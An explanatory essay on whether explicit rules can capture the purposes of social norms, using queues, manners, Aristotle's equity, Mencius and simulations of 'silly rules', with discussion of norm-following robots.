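# Whether explicit rules can capture the underlying purposes of social norms

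## What are a norm, its wording and its purpose?

A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect and demand of one another in a particular kind of situation. Examples include waiting one's turn in a shop, keeping quiet in a library and not staring at strangers. People learn norms and their limits mostly without being told. For example, nobody in a queue complains when a paramedic walks past it. One explanation is that norms serve purposes such as fairness, equality and dignity, and that a person who understands a norm's purpose can work out its limits. If so, anyone who writes a norm down, as a law, a shop notice or an instruction to a machine, would have to find words that convey its limits too.

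### Norms and values

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of each other. A behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a large enough part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies to situations of type S. They also prefer to conform to R in such situations, provided they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform and are perhaps ready to punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Because this preference is conditional, someone who came to believe that nobody else was waiting their turn, or that nobody cared whether she waited hers, would stop wanting to wait.

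Bicchieri limits social norms to situations in which people's interests conflict but all could gain from cooperating. Queuing is an example, because everyone would like to go first but everyone does better in a line than in a pushing crowd. She classes traffic rules as conventions, not social norms, because a driver who wants to stay alive already has enough reason to keep to the same side as everyone else.

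A norm made of expectations can exist even where an observer would never see anyone follow it. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help and then claim a favour in return. Avoiding a norm of reciprocity in this way makes sense only if they all knew it was in force.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give a looser definition, intended for designers of robots. A norm is an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates a norm from a popular habit. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they do insist that others line up at the coffee counter. The definition does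 not include sanctions, because a community might have a norm without ever having needed to punish anyone for breaking it.

Malle and colleagues also distinguish norms from values such as fairness, freedom and dignity, which govern more kinds of action in more contexts. Norms seem to be much narrower. In what they describe as initial research, they asked people to state the norms that applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned belonged to only one scene. Fairness applies to boardrooms, wills and football matches alike, and because it is so broad, it does not by itself tell people how to behave in them.

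The same value can underlie different norms. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) notes that in most of the United Kingdom people board a bus in the order they reached the stop, while in many parts of the United States a passenger who tried to enforce that order would baffle the others. Presumably the American passengers also care about fairness.

### A queue at a pharmacy counter

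An explicit rule is a norm stated in words or code in the form "when C, do A". Suppose a pharmacy with a single counter tells its staff to serve people in order of arrival. In that form, the rule is "when several people are waiting, serve the one who arrived first". The customers were probably already behaving this way, and the rule only states what they expected of each other.

The purpose of a norm is the value or end that it serves and that would justify it. A queue plausibly has several purposes, which John and Millum group under efficiency, equality and fairness. Staff can start on the first customer at once, without finding out who else might come in or how much each needs. Customers can see the length of the line and decide whether to stay. Among people with similar claims, order of arrival also spreads the benefits about as equally as any efficient method could, and comes close to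 a lottery in giving everyone the same chance. John and Millum hold that time spent waiting matters morally only because of what queues do for people and because a person who cuts in takes advantage of everyone else's restraint.

A rule's letter is what its words require, and its spirit is what its purpose requires. The two can differ because, as Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, rules are generalisations, and a generalisation about what will serve a purpose seldom holds in every case. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and lets some reckless adults drive. A "No dogs allowed" sign in a restaurant covers a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear or a pig. Most rules are both over-inclusive, covering cases that their purpose does not reach (the guide dog), and under-inclusive,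 omitting cases that it does reach (the bear).

Suppose the fourth customer in line at the pharmacy collapses. The rule as worded requires the pharmacist to serve the three people ahead before she helps that customer. Nothing that justifies the queue supports this. Order of arrival is a fair way to choose among people whose claims are roughly equal, but John and Millum observe that people rarely rely on it alone where claims plainly differ, as in hospital triage.

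The rule's wording also allows some things that seem unfair. Suppose the first man through the door in the morning is holding places for twenty neighbours, and hands over their prescriptions one after another while they stay at home. The pharmacist is still serving people in order of arrival, but everyone behind the man now waits for twenty-one customers' business instead of one. (If the neighbours turned up at ten o'clock and stepped in beside him, the rule would be less clear, because "arrival" could mean his or theirs.) It is not obvious what wording would forbid what he is doing without also forbidding a woman from collecting for her two parents along with herself, which is the same thing on a small scale and which few people would mind.

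The case of the customer who collapses is easy to fix with a qualifying condition, which is a clause that narrows, widens or suspends a rule. The rule becomes "serve people in order of arrival, unless someone needs urgent medical help". This gives the right answer for the collapsed customer, but people in queues already argue about what counts as "urgent". Allon and Hanany (2012) note in *Cutting in Line* that some customers in retail banks try to get ahead by offering an excuse for their urgency, while in other queues people find cutting in unacceptable and aggressively ban it. The same clause may therefore suit one queue but be too broad or too narrow for another.

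The conditions that qualify a rule do not always serve the rule's purpose. *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2013) opens with the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, an American statute that required messages to be "impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", except that government dispatches took priority. That exception serves some end other than impartiality, presumably the business of the state.

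Whether a rule misses its purpose depends on what we take the purpose to be. John and Millum imagine a shopper with a full cart, who will take five minutes at the checkout, and behind her a shopper with two items, who will take one. If they go in order, they finish after five and six minutes. If they swap, the shopper with two items finishes after one minute and the other after six, which cuts the total from eleven minutes to seven. Judged by efficiency alone, serving people in order of arrival is over-inclusive here, and the shopper with two items ought to go first. Yet John and Millum expect most people to be outraged if she pushed in to correct the inefficiency. Someone who thinks queues exist to save time and someone who thinks they exist to treat people fairly will disagree about which cases the rule gets wrong. Schauer remarks that purposes can also have purposes behind them, so even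 two people who agree on fairness may disagree about what fairness is for.

### What "capture" can mean

The claim that an explicit rule captures a norm's purpose can mean three things, some much stronger than others.

The modest claim is that the rule leads to the right decision in the cases its writers foresaw. A pharmacist who has thought about medical emergencies can write a clause for them, and after a week of dealing with the man who has twenty prescriptions, she can write another for cases like his. Nobody doubts that this is possible for some cases, and it may be all that a small pharmacy needs.

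A stronger claim is that the rule gives the right result in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the pharmacy begins to accept orders by phone, and a customer sends her prescription from the bus. She might count as arriving when she presses the button or when she walks in. Whoever wrote "order of arrival" for people standing in a room had no view on the matter. Schauer holds that even a rule that seems to fit its justification perfectly may fit badly in some circumstance its makers did not and could not have imagined. Malle and colleagues describe a version of this difficulty in robots. Instructions always leave the context and the action underspecified, so a robot that has stored "if C then A" still has to recognise instances of C and select the specific form of A. Similarly, the pharmacy has the wording of its rule but still has to decide whether it covers the customer on the bus.

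The third possibility is that the rule explains why its verdicts are right. A rule can give the right verdicts without doing this. John and Millum compare a shopper who pushes in with one who uses an express checkout. In both cases, someone with a few items is served before a person who arrived earlier, for the sake of efficiency, but people resent only the shopper who pushes in. The rule "serve in order of arrival, except at express checkouts" would sort the two cases correctly without explaining the difference. On John and Millum's account, the shopper at the express checkout keeps to the accepted rules, while the one who pushes in breaks rules that everyone else is putting up with. A rule can just as easily give a reason without specifying the verdicts. "Treat customers fairly" gives a reason for many verdicts, but the pharmacist still has to work out each one.

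### Four questions

Whether explicit rules can capture the purposes of social norms is several questions, and answering one settles less about the others than it might seem to.

It is not obvious that norms have purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a norm can be a means to a goal, but that goal is usually not why the norm emerged, and many norms persist even though they are inefficient and widely unpopular. Queuing is useful, for example, but that does not show that people adopted it for that reason or that people in a queue have its usefulness in mind.

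Even if norms have purposes, Bicchieri's account leaves open whether those purposes determine the norms' limits. On her view, people understand from the start that a norm applies to a certain class of situations. A norm of revenge lapses when the death was a proven accident, and a norm of reciprocity may not apply when the gift was a bribe. Those limits might follow from the purposes of revenge and reciprocity. They might equally be further expectations that people learned along with the rest of the norm and could not derive from anything. In that case, the right verdict about the customer on the floor would be the one that the people in the line expect of each other.

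Whether a list of qualifying conditions can reproduce a norm's limits is a separate question from where those limits come from. Limits that came from custom alone could be as hard to list as limits that came from fairness, and a purpose could in principle have limits simple enough to fit on a notice.

A further question is whether to follow a rule's purpose when it conflicts with the wording. Schauer contrasts two kinds of decision-maker. One treats rules as rules of thumb and sets them aside whenever following them would work against their purpose. The other treats the wording itself as a reason to act, even in those cases. The two could agree on every case in which the pharmacy's rule fails to serve its purpose and still disagree about whether the pharmacist should depart from it.

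## How could fairness, equality and dignity set a norm's limits?

If values such as fairness settle where a norm stops applying, it should be possible to explain how. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, attempt this in an article for *AI Magazine* about what a robot would need to understand before it could follow norms among people. They do not number their premises, but their argument goes something like this:

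1. Norms have limits that competent people grasp without anyone stating them.
2. Standards such as fairness, equality and dignity determine those limits.
3. The limits shift with circumstances, including circumstances that nobody has met before.
4. So adding riders (qualifying conditions) to a norm's wording may still fail to capture its spirit.

Arnold and Scheutz say only that fairness, equality and dignity "may be" the standards that determine a norm's limits. They raise this as one of three difficulties for a robot in a grocery store. The robot might also have to choose between two norms, such as finishing its cleaning and keeping the aisle clear in a medical emergency, or know where in the shop a norm stops applying, for instance beyond the tills, where people have already paid.

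### What competent people grasp

Norms clearly have unspoken limits. Passengers who offer their seats to the elderly don't need to be told to stand up, and nobody takes "stay behind the line" on a subway platform as permission to stand between the line and the track.

Arnold and Scheutz also describe how people react to someone who follows only the literal words of a request. A moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking so that another speaker can finish. Later the moderator invites him to comment, and he shakes his head with his lips pressed together. He is doing what the moderator asked, but everyone finds him churlish. People rarely reprimand or fine someone for this, but they roll their eyes and may trust him less.

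Their clearest example of a purpose setting a limit concerns swearing. Two adults telling each other crude jokes should stop when they walk into an elementary school, but perhaps they can carry on if they are there to do maintenance in the summer, when the building is empty. If a bartender has to bring a child into a rowdy bar for a few minutes, the customers should watch their language. The rule "don't swear in schools" applies to the empty school but not to the bar. Someone who knows that the norm protects children can work out both cases, and probably others, such as a school bus or a video call.

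### Lights, queues and kerbs

The example of swearing does not obviously involve fairness, equality or dignity, and neither do some of the other cases. Order and safety set the limits of the rule that a driver should stop at a red light. She should not wait forever if the light is stuck, or refuse to move when a police officer waves her on. If there is no cross traffic and a car is about to hit her from behind, she obeys the law by staying where she is but defeats its spirit, which Arnold and Scheutz describe as regulating traffic and avoiding harm.

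When the power fails in a grocery store, or the fire alarm goes off, a customer who keeps waiting in line is "not compliant but oblivious". The norm stops applying for a different reason in each case. In a power cut the tills don't work, so there is nothing to take turns for. If the manager comes out with a cash box, there is a reason to queue again, and people would probably expect to keep their places. In a fire the tills may still work, and order of arrival would still be the fair way to use them, but people leave because safety matters more.

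Fairness and equality matter more directly when a shop lets one customer skip the line. Arnold and Scheutz point out that the other customers see this and may infer that they should get the same benefit. Suppose the pharmacist serves a man early because his bus leaves in four minutes. The woman behind him has a bus in six minutes, and the customer behind her is paying for parking. The exception "unless the customer has a bus to catch" covers the man, but it doesn't settle what the pharmacist owes the people who watched. If equality means treating similar claims similarly, she has to let the woman through too, unless she can point to a difference between the two cases. If she grants enough of these requests, the queue stops working. Whether it was fair to let the man through therefore depends partly on how many other people could ask for the same thing, which she can't learn from his case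 alone.

The delivery robot was a real case in Pittsburgh. While waiting for a traffic light, it stood in the middle of a kerb cut, the ramp between the pavement and the road, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to cross. A robot that waits for the light and keeps a reasonable distance from people is following two sensible norms. On Arnold and Scheutz's reading, the spirit of those norms included not interfering with someone whose only path is through the place where one is standing. Equality, or perhaps dignity, seems to be the value at stake, because the wheelchair user, unlike a pedestrian, could not go around the robot. Someone who had never heard of a norm about keeping ramps clear could still work it out by thinking about who uses them. It may also be true that this was simply a conflict between that norm and "wait for the light", and that a robot programmed with both would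 have behaved well.

The last case concerns how exact a rider should be. Many norms apply inside a shop but not on the street, and the area around the door does not clearly belong to either. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that defining the threshold in inches might make such a norm work worse than leaving the threshold vague. Suppose customers must pay before taking anything outside, and the shop defines "outside" as more than twenty inches beyond the door frame. A woman who leans out with a lettuce to ask her husband whether it is the right kind may have broken the rule, while a thief about to run has not broken it yet. Nobody can see the boundary, so the staff would have to measure it, and they would treat two customers an inch apart differently for no reason that either would accept.

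### Must every set of riders fail?

Each of these cases is a problem for a particular rule, and in most of them it is easy to add a rider that solves it. "Wait at a red light, unless the light is broken, an officer waves you on or waiting would cause a collision" covers everything that Arnold and Scheutz describe at traffic lights. The robot needs "do not stop on a ramp". The cases show that some sets of riders fail. To show that riders cannot capture a norm's spirit, one would have to show that every possible set fails, which no number of failed examples can do.

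Arnold and Scheutz conclude that riders "may still not capture" the spirit of a norm. If they mean only that adding a rider doesn't guarantee success, the cases support them, but a designer who believes in riders could agree and keep adding them. Their stronger claim later in the article, that it is impossible to enumerate all the contexts in which a norm applies, needs a further premise.

Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the situations in which a norm applies might have no feature in common. For example, people pay for goods at counters, desks, tills and self-checkout machines, and sometimes at a counter that a clerk has set up outside the shop. No physical description of "the place where you pay" fits them all. They call this kind of category a cluster concept, meaning that its members overlap in various ways without all sharing any one feature. But such a category can still have a finite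 list of members, and a rule could name each one with "or" between them. Arnold and Scheutz accept that a list of alternatives may define some contexts.

A set of riders can also handle circumstances that interact in complicated ways. Suppose the right verdict in a queue depends on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone is ill, whether the tills are working and whether the people in front have agreed to give way. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers, so a table with 1,024 lines can give the right verdict for every combination, however the answers interact. Such a table is just a long set of riders. With thirty questions the table would have more than a billion lines, too many for anyone to write by hand, but it would still exist in principle.

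For every set of riders to fail, then, the list of relevant questions must itself have no end. The missing premise is something like this:

*For any finite set of riders that people can apply without consulting the norm's purpose, circumstances can arise in which the riders give one verdict and the purpose gives another.*

The words "without consulting the norm's purpose" are necessary because, without them, adding "unless this would be unfair" would make a rule match a purpose of fairness in every case, but only by leaving whoever applies the rule to decide what is fair. Arnold and Scheutz sketch a formal rule for giving directions to strangers and similarly suggest adding a condition that the situation be normal.

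Their example of a medical emergency in a library gives the premise some support. People are normally quiet in a library, but paramedics treating someone there may talk. If they carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people in both places should make way and not bother them with other requests. But an electrician making a critical repair to the building's circuits in a utility room should carry on working. The exception for emergencies therefore needs its own exception, which might need another if, for instance, the paramedics need the electrician to restore power to a lift first. Examples like this make the premise plausible but do not prove it, because a few layers of exceptions are not an infinite number.

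A weaker premise might be enough for practical purposes. Perhaps any set of riders that came close to matching a norm's purpose would be too long for anyone to write, learn or apply. That might be true for a shop assistant who has to remember the rule, but not for a computer that can store a million lines. The doorway example suggests that storage is not the only difficulty, because the people who deal with the computer also need to know what it will do.

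Another possibility is to keep revising a norm instead of trying to make it complete. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) consider systems in which the members' values and the governing norms should match. They expect any match to be temporary, because members come and go and both values and norms change. They therefore present finding systematic ways to detect a mismatch and refine the norms as an open challenge for designers. Such a system would never need a final set of riders, but it would still make mistakes in new cases, and someone would have to recognise them.

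### Aristotle and Mencius on exceptions

Aristotle stated a version of the missing premise in the fourth century BC. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that every law is general, but that some matters cannot be stated correctly in general terms. The legislator therefore lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it does not hold in all. Aristotle attributes this defect to the subject matter, human action, rather than to the law or the legislator.

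When an exceptional case comes up, it calls for equity, which corrects the law where its general wording fails. A judge, for example, would supply what the lawgiver would have said if he had been present, and what he would have put into the law if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compares this to a measuring strip that masons used in the Lesbian style of building. It was made of lead, so it bent to the outline of each stone. (The comparison has an awkward side, since a mason cannot use a strip that bends to every stone to find out whether a stone is crooked.)

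On Aristotle's account, the law's own aim justifies departing from its wording. Equity is better than the law where the law fails, but it is still a kind of justice and no better than justice itself. A legislator might be able to write a rider for any case described to him and still be unable to write riders for all cases in advance, so riders may not be enough, even though Aristotle remarks that the lawgiver would have provided for the case in the law. Aristotle asserts that general statements cannot cover some matters, but he doesn't say in this chapter which ones, so queues may not be among them. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller were still arguing about how to apply general rules to awkward cases in the 1950s.

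Mencius, a Confucian philosopher who also lived in the fourth century BC, discusses a single exception in passage 4A17 of the book named after him. Chunyu Kun, a courtier, asks whether the rites forbid men and women to touch, and Mencius says that they do. Chunyu Kun then asks whether a man should give his hand to his sister-in-law if she is drowning. Mencius replies that a man who refused would be a wild beast. He says that not touching is ritual, while giving her his hand is a matter of weighing the circumstances.

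Mencius contrasts ritual with weighing, and so seems to suggest that the norm still applies but something more important outweighs it. He does not claim that the ritual contained an unspoken exception for drowning. A contributor to *Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?*, an online discussion of righteousness in Confucian texts, distinguishes between ritual as a code, which the rescuer violates, and ritual as a virtue. If the virtue consists in treating others with proper respect, the rescuer may not violate it at all, which would bring Mencius closer to Aristotle.

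The reason a rescuer may break a ritual against touching matters for the claim that a norm's purposes determine its limits. If the rescuer acts on the point of the ritual, someone who understood that point could work out the exception. But if saving a life simply outweighs the ritual, no one could work out the exception by thinking about the purpose of not touching, and a list of exceptions would have to include everything that could ever be more important. A fire in a shop outweighs the queue in the same way, since someone can understand why queues are fair without knowing that fires are dangerous.

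Chunyu Kun then tries to extend the exception. He says the whole world is drowning and asks why Mencius doesn't give it his hand. Mencius answers that one saves a drowning world with the Way (his teaching about how to live and govern), and asks whether Chunyu Kun expects him to do it by hand. Chunyu Kun assumes that drowning alone justified the exception, but touching the woman was justified because a hand could pull her out of the water. The customers who see someone skip the line face the same problem, because they can see that the pharmacist made an exception but may not know why.

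### Manners as displays of respect

Dignity plays a larger part in manners than in queues. Buss (1999) argues in *Appearing Respectful* that the essential point of good manners is to let people acknowledge one another's dignity, by which she means the value each person has regardless of what they have done. People acknowledge it indirectly when they consider what others want in deciding what to do, and directly when they are polite. Buss imagines a community in which everyone respects everyone else's right to choose how to live. A woman there who studied her fingernails whenever a neighbour tried to talk to her would still fail to treat that neighbour with respect.

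If politeness exists to express respect, a polite gesture should stop being polite when it expresses something else. What a gesture expresses depends largely on convention. Buss cites David Hume's observation that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, to show that he is leaving the guest in charge of it, while hosts in other countries go out last. A foreign guest might take the Spanish custom as an insult. Buss holds that a polite person may then have good reason to break her own code of manners, because she needs to consider how the other person will interpret her actions.

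A person can also follow the code of manners and still be rude. Buss's example is someone who makes a point of treating a shy stranger with her own group's formality, which reminds him that he is an outsider. The same words and gestures could be polite in another setting. A clause added to the code to rule out this case would have to mention what the formality was meant to convey, which comes close to stating the purpose of manners.

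Mencius treats gifts similarly in passage 2B3. He had accepted gold from the rulers of Song and Xue but refused a larger sum from the king of Qi, and Chen Zhen tells him that he must have been wrong either to accept or to refuse. Mencius says he was right each time. The gold in Song was for a journey, and the gold in Xue was for weapons when he was in danger. The king of Qi had no reason to give him gold, and by giving it anyway he would have been treating Mencius as goods for sale.

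Buss also uses the purpose of manners to criticise entire codes. She describes a code in India that required Untouchables to call their children "calves" and to refer to themselves as humble dogs when they spoke to Brahmins. She considers this code bad manners as well as unjust, because it told one group to deny the dignity of another. Hierarchy alone does not make a code bad manners, since students can defer to their teachers without anyone losing dignity. Buss says that reasonable people disagree about whether a code that tells only men to hold doors open for women expresses a lack of respect. Even if they all accept that manners should acknowledge everyone's dignity, that principle does not settle whether men should follow the code.

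Calhoun (2000), in *The Virtue of Civility*, gives more authority to convention. She defines civility as the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. A display succeeds only if other people can recognise it, and shared norms make that possible. On her view, social consensus also settles which opinions and behaviour deserve a civil response, so the standards of civility may differ from those a moral critic of the society would choose. She therefore thinks philosophers need to rethink how moral virtue relates to following social norms. Love (2017) rejects her account and argues that civility means disputing ideas in ways that respect the intrinsic worth of the people who hold them.

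Buss and Calhoun agree that manners are a way of showing respect, but they disagree about how much a person can work out from understanding respect alone. Buss thinks someone who understands dignity can criticize a code of manners for failing as manners. Calhoun thinks that even someone who understands respect well needs to know the local norms before she can tell what civility requires. Suppose people in one town see letting an old man go to the front of a queue as a kindness, while people in another see it as a comment on his frailty. A visitor who cares about his dignity knows that she should not insult him, but she has to learn from the locals whether to wave him forward. Adding "unless the person behind you is elderly" to the queuing rule might suit the first town but offend people in the second.

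### When the purposes conflict

Fairness can conflict with dignity, just as it conflicts with efficiency in the case of the shopper with two items. Suppose a man whispers to the pharmacist that he has a bowel condition and cannot wait his turn. It seems fair to tell the other customers why he is going ahead of them, but doing so would violate his dignity. If fairness and dignity both limit the queueing norm, they may set different limits, and then neither value determines which limit applies.

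*Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* connects Aristotle's doctrine of equity to conflicts between distributive justice, which concerns fair shares, and corrective justice, which concerns putting wrongs right. *Manners and the Moral Life* (2018) gives manners three functions: helping social life go well, showing respect and ennobling our animal nature. The first two can conflict. A dinner guest who ignores another guest's insulting remark may keep the evening pleasant but fail to show respect to the person it insulted.

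Buss accepts that such conflicts occur and that a person sometimes has to be rude to save someone's life, but she does not think this makes politeness morally unimportant. She also doubts that politeness always gives way. She writes that there are probably many occasions when people ought to break a promise, trespass or even cause minor physical pain to avoid hurting someone's feelings. She recommends deciding such cases by whatever balancing test people use for competing rights, but she does not say what that test is.

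But her account suggests a good reply to the objection. Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because one purpose depends on another. If a man is courteous to a woman while he openly ruins her most serious interests, his courtesy no longer expresses the respect it usually does, so dropping it would not make him any less respectful. Similarly, a pharmacist who made a dying customer wait his turn would not be treating him as an equal.

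When the purposes really do conflict, they can still set a norm's limit together. Often much more is at stake for one purpose than for the others, and people find the case easy. When the purposes are closely balanced, we should expect people to be unsure where the norm stops, or to disagree about it, if purposes set limits. People do disagree about holding doors and about whether urgency excuses skipping ahead in a bank queue. This is some evidence that purposes set limits, though people might also disagree because they learned different customs.

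The reply requires weakening Arnold and Scheutz's claim that values determine a norm's limits. Someone who knows all of a norm's purposes also needs to know how much each one matters in the situation, and neither Buss nor Arnold and Scheutz explain how to work that out. But conflicts between purposes don't prove that riders must fail, because a rule can include weights. For example, a clinic could give patients points for medical need and waiting time, and see the patient with the most points first.

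The pharmacist may be able to be fair to the other customers and also protect the man's dignity. She can tell them that he has a good reason for going first but keep the reason to herself, which works as long as they trust her.

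## Do social norms really rest on such purposes?

Arnold and Scheutz assume that norms serve values such as fairness. This is plausible for queueing, but less plausible for wearing black to a funeral, or for taking hats off in a church but covering heads in a synagogue, because no value seems to determine the colour or whether people cover their heads.

### What "the purpose of a norm" could mean

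*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a norm among some Latin American groups of adding a handful of ash to the pot when preparing maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that causes dementia and can kill. The cooks generally can't say why they add it, except that it is their tradition.

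The purpose of this norm could mean any of four things. The first is its origin, which is whatever led people to start adding ash. That may have had nothing to do with health; perhaps somebody liked the taste. The second is the effect that keeps the norm going. This could be better health, if families who used ash did better than those who didn't, or it could be that neighbours frown on a cook who leaves it out. The third is the cooks' own reason for adding ash, which is to keep to tradition. The fourth is the value that would justify the norm, which is health, whether or not any of the cooks has thought of that.

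People can also follow the same norm from different motives. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who comply with a norm as an end in itself from those who comply for some further reason, such as fear of punishment. One customer may wait her turn because she thinks pushing in is wrong, while the man behind her waits because he doesn't want anyone to shout at him.

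These differences affect where a norm stops applying. Suppose a family starts to get plenty of niacin from other food. If health sets the norm's limits, the norm no longer applies to them. But a cook who has never heard of niacin has no reason to stop adding ash, and her neighbours will go on expecting it. Limestone has the same effect as ash, but she couldn't work out from tradition alone that it was an acceptable substitute. A value can therefore justify a norm without helping anyone find its limits. Purposes can explain how competent people know when a norm lapses only if those people have some grasp of the purposes.

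### Arbitrary conventions and silly rules

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that many regularities in behaviour solve coordination problems, in which people mainly want their actions to fit with everyone else's and more than one arrangement would work. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Someone who knew only the convention's purpose could not work out which side to drive on.

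Bicchieri would reply that a convention of this kind is not a social norm. But people also punish each other for breaking rules that seem just as arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance gives no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their main example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep their arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows, used nine and shot most of the game with a shotgun. These practices are norms, not just habits, because the villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

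Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulation to find out how silly rules might help a group. Each group has 100 members, who meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider has a chance to break a rule against one member, the victim, while the other member looks on. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation they see, and the outsider obeys only if the onlooker is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 point if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change either way. Punishers lose a little of their score at every meeting to signal that they are punishers. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, but they learn from each meeting, and they can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero.

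If a proportion θ of the members are punishers, a victim under an important rule can expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 points. Leaving costs aside, the group is worth belonging to only if more than half its members are punishers. Silly rules add meetings without replacing any of the important ones. If nine in ten meetings concern a silly rule, a member sees ten onlookers for every important meeting instead of one, so she can learn at little risk whether the group enforces its rules.

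Whether silly rules helped a group depended on what its members already knew. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of that figure, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them were more likely to collapse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members unsure of the figure, as though each had seen two onlookers in the past instead of fifty. A single onlooker who failed to punish now lowered a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, rather than to about 59%. When silly rules were a small burden, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten meetings were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In a third set of simulations, only 40% of members were punishers, so everyone would do better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

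Köster and colleagues tested a related idea with artificial agents that learned everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. Agents could also fire a beam, which lost them 20 points and their target 35. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points. Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

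Groups with no taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came so long after eating it. Groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, avoided the poison better than groups with one. They had more violations on which to practise punishing, and agents learned to leave taboo berries alone only after others had learned to punish accurately. The two-taboo groups earned higher total rewards only in the middle stages of training, possibly because punishing agents for eating harmless berries wastes points. In the journal version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) also found that the harmless taboo improved overall returns.

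Both results depend on assumptions about enforcement. In the first simulation, the same members punish violations of both silly and important rules. If the people who enforced dress codes ignored theft, a newcomer could not learn from watching them whether her property was safe. In the berry game, the experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them. Neither model includes a process by which a group adopts a silly rule.

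Even if silly rules do help groups in these ways, knowing the benefit would not tell anyone exactly what a particular rule covers. A taboo on any other harmless berry would have given the agents the same practice. If the ban on bright feathers helps the Awá by showing who enforces norms, a ban on dark feathers would help them equally, so someone who knew this could not work out whether a reddish-brown feather was acceptable. *Reading the Room* (2026) relies on the same feature of arbitrary norms to test whether language models can learn what a community expects. It uses 48 arbitrary norms, including one of writing more than 400 words, so that a model has to learn each one from the community and can't draw on what it already knows.

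### Benefits that nobody understands

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people depend on many rules whose benefits they could not explain. In his view, nobody designed these rules, and they spread because the groups that happened to follow them prospered, perhaps without knowing why.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make bitter cassava, a root crop that releases cyanide, safe to eat by scraping, grating and washing it over several days. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a woman who skipped the extra steps would notice only that she had saved a lot of work. But enough poison could remain to cause illness after years of eating it.

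The cassava norm has an important purpose, but a follower who tried to work out the norm's limits might get them wrong. She could reasonably suppose that the process was meant to remove the bitterness, and conclude that she could stop once it was gone. So people can not only follow a norm without seeing its purpose, as with the ash in the maize, but also mistake another purpose for the one that matters.

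The social theorist Jon Elster warned against assuming that every custom has a hidden benefit. A practice may have a useful effect by accident, so the effect explains the practice only if some mechanism lets it keep the practice going. Cassava processing has a plausible mechanism, since families who skipped steps would fall ill and others would be less likely to copy them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that human societies are likely to develop silly rules "for good functional reasons", but in their simulation each group's rules are fixed from the start. They show that silly rules can be useful, but it would take a further argument to show that groups have them for that reason.

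Elster's warning applies to queues as well, since their usefulness doesn't show why people queue. He also thought that social norms are often not concerned with outcomes at all. People disapprove of someone who offers a stranger money for her place in a queue, although the stranger is free to refuse and nobody else would lose a place. (A defender of purposes might say that the offer treats equal standing in the queue as something money can buy.)

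*Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes a simpler explanation for much norm enforcement. People tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events make them uncomfortable, so they are friendlier to someone who behaves as usual. Some of the anger at a man who pushes into a queue could be this discomfort. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a paramedic who runs past the queue is also doing something unusual, and nobody minds.

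### Norms that serve some people, or nobody

Some norms exist to keep other people down, and everyone understands that purpose. Louisiana's Separate Car Act of 1890 required railways to carry black and white passengers in separate accommodation, but it exempted nurses who were looking after children of the other race. The exemption suggests that the aim was to stop black passengers from travelling as the equals of white ones, rather than simply to keep the races apart, since a black nurse with a white child was plainly there as a servant. The Act wrote into law a norm that many white people already enforced. The norm's purpose set its limits, but someone who tried to derive those limits from fairness, equality and dignity would have got them wrong.

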